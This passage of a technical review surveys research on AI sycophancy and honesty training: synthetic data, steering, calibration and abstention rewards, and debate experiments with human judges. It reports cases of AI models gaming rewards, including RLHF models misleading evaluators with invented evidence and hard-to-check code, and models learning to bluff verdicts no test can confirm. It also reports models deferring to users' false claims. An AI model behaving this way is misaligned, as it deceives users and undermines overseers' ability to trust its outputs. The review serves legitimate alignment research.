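Mytsyk and colleagues also ran three earlier methods on SmolLM3-3B: synthetic data, pinpoint tuning, and SMART, which searches for good chains of reasoning and then reinforces them. They used the same training and test questions as for the Bayesian Truth Serum reward, but trained each method on the training questions both with and without a user's opinion. They then tested each method with the training prompt and with a new prompt that also asked for a prediction of how many people would answer "true".

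| Method | Answers changed by the opinion, training prompt | Accuracy with the opinion, training prompt | Answers changed by the opinion, new prompt | Accuracy with the opinion, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 24% → 1% | 77% → 99% | 27% → 2% | 73% → 95% |
| Pinpoint tuning | 24% → 3% | 77% → 96% | 27% → 19% | 73% → 61% |
| SMART | 23% → 17% | 78% → 78% | 31% → 16% | 69% → 83% |

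Synthetic data worked on both prompts, but pinpoint tuning worked only on the training prompt. On the new prompt, pinpoint tuning lowered accuracy from 91% to 76% even when the user gave no opinion, so training 32 heads on a single format had damaged more than the model's response to users' opinions. Each figure comes from one training run, and the researchers' version of pinpoint tuning used small add-on weight matrices instead of updating the heads directly.

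The user opinions in this dataset are always wrong. On a true/false question, a model can therefore score 100% by contradicting the user, which could explain the 99% for synthetic data. In the data of Wei and colleagues, contradicting the user would have been wrong half the time. Irpan and colleagues also used only wrong suggestions, but their questions had several options, so ruling out the user's choice wouldn't reveal the answer. Testing on questions where the user is right would show whether either set of models had learned to contradict people.

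### Overcorrection

Even a model that has learned to ignore opinions, and not to contradict them, may have learned too much. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(user gives this opinion if it is true) / P(user gives this opinion if it is false)

Users who answer true/false questions by flipping a coin are as likely to be right as wrong, so their opinions should not change the model's confidence. Users who are right on 80% of the questions are four times as likely to be right as wrong. If such a user disagrees with a model that is 95% sure of its answer, the model should become 83% sure and keep its answer. A model that is 60% sure should fall to 27% and switch. Training on users who flip coins teaches the model to keep its answer in both cases.

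This training does more harm when the user brings evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a two-turn test. The model first answers a question alone. If it is right, the user suggests a particular wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. Giving up the right answer counts as unsupported yielding. If the model is wrong, it receives a note supporting the correct answer, presented either as a reference or as the user's own claim. Switching to the correct answer counts as rational updating.

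The researchers applied the test to four datasets, covering popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), obscure facts (PopQA), claims to verify (EX-FEVER) and algebra problems (AQuA). These are the averages before any intervention:

| Model | Gives up a right answer under pressure | Corrects a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrects it after the user makes the same point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
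| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The models were too easily moved by bare doubt, yet they made less use of good evidence when it came from the user.

Ma and colleagues then trained each model with DPO to keep correct answers under pressure. After training, the two Llama models and Gemma yielded less on all four datasets, but at least one measure of updating got worse in 9 of those 12 model-dataset combinations. Qwen3, which had yielded least before training, yielded more on every dataset.

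Llama-3.1-8B had the worst losses. On EX-FEVER, yielding fell by 32.9 points, but correction after a reference note fell by 53.7. Some of that loss may be harmless, because EX-FEVER answers are either true or false, and a model that changes its answer after any follow-up will correct all its mistakes without using the note. The test had no neutral follow-up to measure this habit. The results on AQuA are harder to dismiss, because its problems have five options and changing a wrong answer doesn't guarantee a correct one. On AQuA, yielding fell by 25.9 points, while correction after the user supplied a worked solution fell by 53.2.

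*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found a similar connection in larger models. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was attributed either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. The suggestion was correct on half the questions, all of which the model had first answered wrongly. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% versus 78%), but it also adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion much less often (27% versus 98%). Instructing models not to defer to the user also made them less responsive to other sources.

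This comparison alone can't show that reducing sycophancy causes stubbornness, since Opus 5 may hold its initial answers more firmly for other reasons. An experiment on two small open models gives better evidence. The researchers chose 1,000 of each model's billions of weights, using only examples of sycophancy and of ordinary behaviour they wanted to preserve, and set those weights to zero. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their performance on general benchmarks barely changed.

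Telling a frontier model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference to how often it followed the user's false claim. This suggests that much of the factual sycophancy in these tests comes from the model giving unsupported claims too much weight, rather than adjusting its answer to its audience. If so, a remedy would have to teach models which claims deserve weight.

### Whether balanced data is enough

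Wei and colleagues included users who are right, which is the usual reply to worries about overcorrection. This keeps a model from being rewarded for contradicting everyone, but a model that ignores users completely would still score perfectly on their data. No user in the data offers a reason, and the filter removes the claims the model gets wrong, where a user's evidence would be most useful.

A better balance would combine examples of resisting pressure with examples of accepting evidence. Ma and colleagues tried this, again with DPO. Of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, 9 improved on yielding and on both measures of updating, while 7 improved on some measures and got worse on others. Their counting rule is strict, and one of the seven was counted for a drop of half a point. Others got substantially worse on a measure, such as Qwen3 on TruthfulQA, where yielding rose by 17.5 points.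 SFT on the preferred answers gave a similar result, with trade-offs in 6 of 16 cases. This balance therefore helps considerably, but not reliably enough for a developer to skip testing both behaviours.

Ma and colleagues suggest that yielding to pressure and updating on evidence are hard to separate because they share internal mechanisms. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding were also among the top 50 for updating. Pressure and evidence also shifted the network's activations in similar directions. Part of this similarity may reflect the general effect of receiving a follow-up message, because the researchers measured both shifts against a conversation without one.

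Their proposed remedy is a form of steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model answers. They estimate one vector for yielding and another for updating, then remove from each the part that points along the other:

new yielding vector = yielding vector − its projection onto the updating vector

and the same with the roles reversed. In principle, a developer can then push against yielding without also pushing against updating. On TruthfulQA, the number of settings that improved both measures of updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. The gains were small. Qwen3's best setting left yielding unchanged and raised updating by 1.3 points, which is a single question on a test of this size. Ma and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and it doesn't yet offer a practical fix.

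### Advice, long conversations and further RLHF

People often ask assistants for advice on questions that have no answer key. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or other harms. The original method can't be applied directly here, because no dataset has a true-or-false label for whether someone was right to stop speaking to their brother. Consistency training doesn't need a label, but it needs a version of the question without the user's view. In a request for advice, that view shapes the whole story, and removing it may change the right advice.

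Training on factual questions may also fail to reduce other kinds of sycophancy. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad removed the weights behind factual sycophancy, they found no consistent evidence that the same weights support excessive praise of a user's work or excessive validation of their moral views. Wei and colleagues did see modest transfer on political and philosophical questions, but those were multiple-choice questions in which the user had stated a position.

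MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) reports that the context of a long conversation can lead a model to mirror the user's viewpoints. Such a conversation may reveal the user's beliefs over dozens of messages, whereas the synthetic examples state them in one sentence next to the question. A model could learn to ignore that sentence and still respond to hints spread across a conversation.

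Developers may also run RLHF after this training, with a reward that still favours agreement. The formula from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* can be used to estimate the effect. Suppose synthetic data has already cut agreement with a false claim to 1%, and one agreeing answer in ten is unusually persuasive, as in the earlier example. RLHF would raise agreement to only about 2% at an optimization pressure of 1, but to 89% at a pressure of 3. The earlier training therefore protects well against mild pressure but very little against strong pressure, unless the developer also corrects the reward or keeps the synthetic examples in the training mix.

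None of these methods gives a model much new knowledge. When Mytsyk and colleagues trained SmolLM3 on synthetic data, its accuracy rose from 97% to 98% on questions without a user's opinion and by 22 points on questions with one. The model could already answer nearly all the questions, and after training, one particular cue, the user's opinion, no longer changed its answers.

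## Training on rewards computed from checked answers

Computing the reward from a verified label removes the rater's approval from it, whereas balancing the data removes one cue that a model can use to win that approval. Using verified labels works only if the label covers everything that makes an answer right, and it gives the model an incentive to guess.

### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used ordinary RLHF for the main runs in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In a follow-up on the same tasks, they rewarded only correct answers.

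One task came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. Several readers with no time limit had established the correct answers. The other task came from APPS, a set of programming problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

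For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. Because they had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, they imitated how their evaluators checked programs. In a pilot, evaluators had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

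Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had written them. For the reading task, 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes per answer and could refer to the passage. For the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

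| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise. In the first run, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

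The students put slightly more effort into the programs written after RLHF, spending 558 seconds against 540 and writing slightly more tests. But these programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely on those tests. In one case, a program from the RLHF model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its mistake was easy to find. On the reading task, the arguments written after RLHF contradicted themselves less and contained more convincing invented evidence.

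Wen and colleagues then trained the model with a reward only for correctness, given when it chose the right answer or passed every test. Evaluators judged its answers to 160 of the original 250 questions per task. This time correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the model misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong.

On the reading task, part of that improvement came from weaker arguments. The reward depended only on the choice of answer, so training did nothing to make the arguments convincing or truthful, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

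The programming result is more informative because a program computed the reward in both runs. The difference was whether it ran two tests or all of them, so automatic checking doesn't by itself prevent misleading answers. If the check covers only what a hurried evaluator would look at, training on it has much the same effect as training on the evaluator's approval.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

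Rewards based on even a complete check can train a model to say things it has no grounds for. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is q, guessing earns q on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing earns more on average for any q above 0.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Even a random date is a better choice than abstaining under this scoring, because it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

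A model with no information about a birthday reports truthfully by saying so. To make that the better choice, a developer can subtract a penalty, λ, for a wrong answer while an abstention still earns 0. Answering then earns more than abstaining when

q − λ(1 − q) > 0, which means q > λ / (1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 sets the break-even confidence at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with chance q of being right earns q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, on average, so answering earns more than abstaining only when q is above 50%.

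They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives the averages over all four for Llama-3.1-8B when it could read retrieved documents:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The right-or-wrong reward gave the highest accuracy and almost eliminated abstention. Compared with that reward, TruthRL lowered accuracy by 7.8 points but also lowered wrong answers by 28.9 points. When the TruthRL model answered, it was right 70% of the time, versus 52% under the right-or-wrong reward. Some of the lost correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and losing those doesn't make the model's reporting less truthful. Others may have been answers the model knew but withheld, and the totals don't show how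 many there were of each.

On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method could answer, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%. The model trained on the right-or-wrong reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns a, the break-even confidence for answering is (1 + a)/2, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to 25%, 50% and 75%. The abstention rate on CRAG rose with the reward, from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%. The researchers preferred a reward of 0 because it gave the highest "truthfulness score", the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. But this score uses the same weights as the reward used to train that model. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model given 0.5 for abstaining would score 51.6 and the model given 0 would score 49.2. The best reward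 for abstaining depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who receives it.

### Training models to state or follow a confidence level

A fixed penalty for wrong answers builds a single confidence threshold into the model. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the prompt instead. For a threshold t, the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t).

An early attempt by Wu and colleagues to train a model this way failed because the model's rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced much of the failure to GRPO. In a group of three abstentions and one wrong answer, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1 with a penalty of 1, and 0, 0, 0 and −9 with a penalty of 9. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so in both cases the wrong answer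 gets −1.73 and each abstention gets +0.58. The size of the penalty affects the normalized rewards only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare. TruthRL also uses standard GRPO, so the trained model may not exactly match the 50% break-even point implied by its reward.

He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, to stop the very large penalties at those targets from dominating training. This produced a single 4-billion-parameter model that responds to the target. Across eight tests, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions the model answered from about 68% to 81%.

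That is real control, though 81% is still below the 90% requested. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, accuracy fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average, compared with 39 after ordinary right-or-wrong training. The method therefore barely helped on facts that the model mostly didn't know.

A model can also learn to state its own confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence, c, and receives

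reward = correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has chance q of being right, the average reward works out to

q² − (c − q)²

The squared gap is zero only when the stated confidence equals the real chance, and q² is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore earns the highest average reward by giving that answer and stating its real chance of being right. For example, an answer that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average when the model states 60%, but only 0.20 when it states 100%.

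Not every penalty on confidence has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and is stated at 50% confidence gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% confidence gets 0, so training would favour the wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.37 after right-or-wrong training and 0.03 after RLCR. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% after right-or-wrong training and 62.1% after RLCR.

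A model could also get a small calibration error by stating 62% for every answer. RLCR did only moderately better than this. Given one right and one wrong answer, the model put more confidence in the right one 69% of the time. After right-or-wrong training, the figure was 50%, which is no better than chance.

In a comparison by He and colleagues, RLCR scored higher than their own method with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214) but lower with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.236 against 0.261). The score rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones more heavily at higher targets.

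### Long answers

A biography contains dozens of claims, and no single reference answer covers them all. The usual approach is to split the text into separate claims, check each against retrieved documents, and reward the share that the documents support. Rewarding only that share favours very short answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a study of long-form factuality, describes a common correction in which developers add one reward for the number of supported claims and another for relevance, which a language model judges.

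Padding an answer can also raise its share of supported claims. An answer with 3 false claims out of 10 has an error rate of 30%, and adding 20 true but trivial claims lowers the rate to 10% without correcting any errors. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the report on a medical model, identifies this problem and weights the claims instead of counting them equally. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) replaces the general rewards for detail and relevance with a list of key points for each question.

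Independent tests of long-form methods are discouraging so far. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five published methods for training factual models, and none reproduced in full. They also applied the methods to Llama-3.1-8B and compared them on two sets of long answers and two of short ones. Only two results, both on long answers, were significantly better than the untrained model's.

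The rewards themselves partly explain this. One method, FactGRPO, divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. An answer with 4 supported claims out of 5 scores 0.67, and one with 40 out of 50 scores 0.78, although both are 80% accurate. The reward also counts supported claims that are irrelevant to the question, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contained some. With another method, KnowRL, the score on short factual questions rose from 2.0 to 5.7, but that score excludes refusals, and the model declined most of the questions.

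These reruns leave open whether long-form training can work. Amatya and colleagues gave FactGRPO only a tenth of its published training steps, and FLAME's factual gain did reproduce, though its answers became less helpful than the original results had suggested. Checking is the more general problem, because changing the source of evidence or the judge model changed the scores more than any of the training methods did. A language model that judges whether search results support a claim can still approve a false one.

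### Paying for a verdict that no test can confirm

Sometimes a program can check one possible answer to a question but not the other. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this with models that had to say whether a short Python function was correct. A model that answered "buggy" also had to give an input on which the function fails, and a program could check this by running the function on that input. No set of tests can confirm the answer "correct", since the function may still fail on an untested input.

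The model received a reward of b for answering "correct", whether or not that was true, and r for answering "buggy" with a counterexample that worked. If the counterexample failed, it received nothing. Answering "correct" on a buggy function was therefore a bluff that was always rewarded. Hidden tests would have exposed these bluffs, but the researchers deliberately left those tests out of the reward so that each bug represented one that real tests would miss.

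Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that work. On a buggy function, an honest attempt earns p × r on average and a bluff earns b. The simple rule is that training should preserve honesty when

p × r / b > 1

The 3-billion-parameter coder model had a success rate of 0.735, so the break-even ratio of r to b is 1/0.735, or 1.36. When r is 1.2 times b, the success rate times the ratio is 0.88, and the rule predicts bluffing. When r is 1.5 times b, the product is 1.10, and the rule predicts honesty.

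This rule leaves out the functions that really are correct. Training makes the model more likely to answer "correct" on those, and some of that change carries over to the buggy ones. The fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is

p̃ × r / b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ measures the pull from the correct functions. This pull fades as the model settles on one verdict for them, because a group of identical answers with identical rewards produces no update.

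For both code models, the fuller condition initially requires the simple rule's product to be about 2.1. The coder at r/b = 1.5 should therefore bluff more at first, even though the simple rule predicts that it will end up honest. It would recover only if it was still attempting counterexamples once the pull toward bluffing had faded.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the simple rule on the two code models, on school mathematics, and on logic puzzles about whether a conclusion follows from given rules. No run with a product above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as honest verdicts on at most 20% of the items where bluffing increases the reward. On code, the runs with a product of 0.95 collapsed, while verdicts stayed honest in the runs at 2. In the runs at 1.25, the share of honest verdicts fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training stopped. This fits the predicted dip, but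 the exact threshold on code remains uncertain.

A run that starts with the product slightly below 1 can survive if the model gets better at honest attempts before it stops making them. On one set of puzzles, all four runs that started at 0.95 fell and then recovered as the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which took the product above 1. The researchers also ran a control that rewarded honest verdicts at random. Its average reward matched the checked reward at the start, but better attempts earned nothing extra. In nine matched pairs that started below 1, every control run collapsed, while five of the checked runs survived and two were undecided. So the check matters because it rewards improvement, and a larger average reward can't fully replace it.

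A probe fitted before training could still separate the two kinds of puzzle after a collapse, which supports calling the behaviour bluffing.

### Paying too much, and paying less later

Raising r strengthens the push towards "buggy", which eventually spreads to functions that are correct. At a product of 2, the two code models called 79% and 78% of correct functions correct, about as many as before training. At a product of 3, they called only 45% and 52% of them correct. They also labelled 93% and 87% of buggy functions buggy, so a developer who measured honesty only on buggy functions would think training had gone very well. Each of these results comes from a single run.

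Bottman and Oblomkov suggest giving large rewards at first and reducing them once the model's success rate has risen. They tried this on harder logic puzzles, where the success rate was 0.66. An initial phase that rewarded only checked answers raised it to 0.77. They then set r/b to 1.39. Multiplying this by the success rate gives 0.92 for the original rate and 1.07 for the improved one.

In three runs, the improved model stayed at least 67% honest and finished at 78–82%. Models trained at that ratio from the start fell to 4–15% and finished at 20–47%. By the same reasoning, the coder at r/b = 1.2 would need a success rate above 0.83 before the cut. The researchers tested the schedule only on logic puzzles, so whether it works on code is unknown.

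The same arithmetic applies to rewards for abstaining. Adding λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, to every reward leaves GRPO's updates unchanged. A correct answer then earns 1 + λ, a wrong one earns 0, and "I don't know" always earns λ. When a small model answered school mathematics problems, it was right 70% of the time. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems, but in a run with a penalty of about 3, it kept answering.

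A penalty of 9 corresponds to a 90% confidence target. The model failed to report the truth here too, because it claimed not to know the answer to almost every problem. Ideally, it would have kept answering the problems it found easy and declined the rest.

### Questions without an answer key

All these methods need a reference answer, a set of tests or a counterexample that a program can run. For questions with none of these, a developer has to hope that the honesty a model learned on checkable questions carries over.

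The benefit carries over at least partly to other checkable questions. TruthRL trained on factual questions, but it also reduced wrong answers on a set of school mathematics problems from 16.3% to 12.7% and slightly raised accuracy. Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA models on six other question sets. Across these, calibration error averaged 0.40 before training, 0.46 after right-or-wrong training and 0.21 after RLCR. These results are encouraging, but an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still too large for a user to take the stated confidence at face value.

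This training seems to transfer less well to a different kind of answer. Amatya and colleagues found that two methods built for short questions with reference answers failed on long ones. KnowRL's answers became long and imprecise, while FAITH's shrank to a single word. FAITH's training examples were very short, so its failure may reflect their format more than the model's honesty. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, rewarding the correct choice improved the model's choices, but its arguments for them were unconvincing.

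None of these results measures honesty on questions without an answer key. Bottman and Oblomkov say they did not test open-ended tasks. To test this directly, experimenters would need questions whose answers can't be checked when computing the training reward but can be checked afterward, such as ones that specialists can settle given enough time.

The effect of user pressure also needs a separate test. The questions in the abstention and calibration experiments didn't include a user's opinion, so the results can't show whether a model would keep its answer, or its "I don't know", when a user pushed for something else. Mytsyk and colleagues did reduce this kind of switching with a reward based on correct answers, but they tested it on true/false questions with known answers.

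## Experiments on human raters: expertise, AI assistance and debate

When there is no answer key, a developer has to rely on someone's judgment, and several methods can improve it. The experiments below measure how accurate ratings become with these methods. The researchers didn't train a model on the ratings, so the results only describe the quality of a possible training signal, and a model trained on it could still be untruthful.

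### What misleads raters

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how different kinds of error affect raters' overall quality scores. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly from four language models. Another group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, irrelevance and refusal to answer. A regression estimated that refusals lowered the quality score most and that factual errors had a much smaller effect.

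The error marks also had problems. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that answered a different request. The crowdworkers marked these texts as factually wrong more often, although the request doesn't affect whether a text's statements are true and the instructions said to judge facts in absolute terms. They seem to have formed a low opinion of the whole text and then marked errors to match.

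To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues gave the models a hidden instruction to write assertively or cautiously. They also checked 300 texts for each kind of error themselves, to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without a tone instruction, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

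A model trained on these judgments would receive less reward for expressing doubt, even when its information supports doubt. However, the researchers knew what they were testing, so their own labels aren't an independent standard. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality score, but this could be because confident wording raised the scores or because better answers sounded more confident.

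### Expertise, time and sources

Hiring experts as raters may help little if their expertise is only self-declared. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people on whether "they" in a sentence was singular or plural. Crowdworkers who declared expertise in English scored 68.5%, and those who didn't scored 69.0%. Language students recruited locally scored 80.8%, although English was their second language. The recruitment site may not have made clear that "expertise" meant linguistics, and the students may also have paid more attention.

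Specialists with proven expertise can struggle too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level researchers to check claims in long AI-written reports. The reports answered questions that these specialists had posed in fields where they had published. About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and most of those contained an error the research team had planted. The specialists got only 60.8% of the tests right. The study had no lay group for comparison, so their training may still have helped a great deal.

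They did much better when they reviewed someone else's argument. In later rounds, an AI agent searched the literature and, wherever it disagreed with the current label, offered a verdict with evidence. The specialist then decided which argument was stronger. After one such round, accuracy on the tests was about 80%, higher than the specialists' original 61% or the agent's 73%. Specialists switched to the agent's verdict four times out of five when it was right and they had been wrong, and about one time in six when it was wrong and they had been right. When both were wrong, which happened on 11% of the tests, the final label was always wrong.

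Two more rounds with stronger agents brought accuracy to 90.9%. Some of that gain may have come from reviewing the same claims again, since no comparison group did so without an agent.

Extra time can also help. On the hard questions in QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues used, readers with no time limit scored 89%, while readers with 45 seconds scored below 50% (cited in Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*). But the hard questions are defined as those that hurried readers got wrong, so the gap exaggerates the value of time.

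*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides the best figures on how much access to sources helps raters. Participants answered difficult two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Those answering from their own knowledge scored 55%. Ten others, who searched the web for about 20 minutes per question without AI help, averaged 73%. The two groups came from different hiring sites and answered different sets of questions, so the 18-point difference is only a rough guide. Scores among the ten ranged from 50% to 90%, which suggests choosing good raters could matter as much as giving them sources.

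### How debate and consultancy work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to judge answers that they can't check alone. A typical experiment runs as follows:

1. The experimenter takes a question with two candidate answers, one right and one wrong.
2. Two copies of a model each receive one answer to defend.
3. Over several rounds, usually three, each debater argues for its answer and attacks the other's case. In some versions, the judge can ask questions.
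4. The judge, who knows less than the debaters, picks an answer and gives a confidence level.

In consultancy, a single model defends one answer with no opponent, and the judge questions the model over the same number of rounds as in debate. The assigned answer is right half the time. Consultancy serves as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF, where a rater sees a persuasive answer and nobody argues against it. The comparison is harsh on RLHF, because a judge who always believes the consultant scores only 50%, while most assistants are right more often than that.

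The argument for debate is that it is easier to refute a lie than to sustain one. Suppose a judge must decide whether California or Georgia grows more peaches. The debater for Georgia can point out that Georgia is known as the Peach State. In a consultancy, where there is no opponent, the judge might accept that. In a debate, the opponent can reply that the nickname doesn't show how many peaches Georgia grows, and quote the harvest figures. If the Georgia debater then invents some figures, the opponent can challenge those too. Each false statement gives the opponent something else to refute, while the honest debater only has to keep to the facts.

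This argument depends on the judge being able to recognise a good rebuttal. A judge who can't tell real harvest figures from invented ones may decide by tone instead. The true answer may also need a long explanation when the false one is simple, and a dishonest debater can appeal to what the judge already believes.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with an AI judge in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They used moral dilemmas and other disputed questions, and treated a model's consistent answer as its belief. Models were more persuasive when they defended that belief. But when another AI judge compared a model's arguments for and against its belief, it rated the arguments against higher in quality, particularly clarity and relevance. A rater who rewards well-made arguments could therefore reward insincere ones. Whoever spoke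 second also had an advantage, so in their later study the group had both debaters write at the same time.

### Human judges in debate experiments

In early experiments, judges answered questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancy with a person. With AI debaters and consultants, the figures were 78% and 80%, which did not differ significantly. The models of the time argued poorly for wrong answers, so judges could often catch a dishonest AI consultant without an opponent's help.

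Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy in Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Recchia and colleagues report that Khan's group also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

Judges in those studies had no reason to care which answer was true. Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which people hold strong views, and recruited 34 judges with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o, with access to relevant sources, played the debaters and the consultant. Judges answered before and after each session.

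| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream judges lost accuracy in consultancy mainly because they gave in to consultants who were wrong. When a consultant argued against their correct answer, they abandoned it 60% of the time. Since consultants were right only about half the time, deferring to them pulls a judge's accuracy towards 50%. Much of debate's 15-point lead over consultancy among mainstream judges therefore comes from consultancy lowering their accuracy. Debate raised accuracy about seven points above the judges' starting point in each group. Among sceptics, debate's lead over consultancy was not statistically significant.

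Judges were also better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, though still not well calibrated. The average squared gap between their confidence and correctness was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who said "50%" every time would score 0.25. The experiment didn't include people who read the same sources without debate, so it can't separate the effect of the opposing arguments from the effect of the evidence in them.

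*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), reports the most recent test. Across five experiments, 507 people judged statements on science and technology topics that few non-specialists know well, such as the state of nuclear fusion research. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, for example that nobody has achieved controlled fusion on Earth. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in turns of up to 100 words.

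Among the 92 people who read a debate about a statement and then judged that statement, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with 21% switching from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong. Among the 80 in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The improvement is statistically significant, but accuracy starts below chance and ends only a little above it. With 92 judges, guessing could plausibly produce 57.6%, and the nine-point gap between the two groups at the end could also be due to chance. People who began with the false general belief improved most, from 20% to 44%, but were still wrong more often than right.

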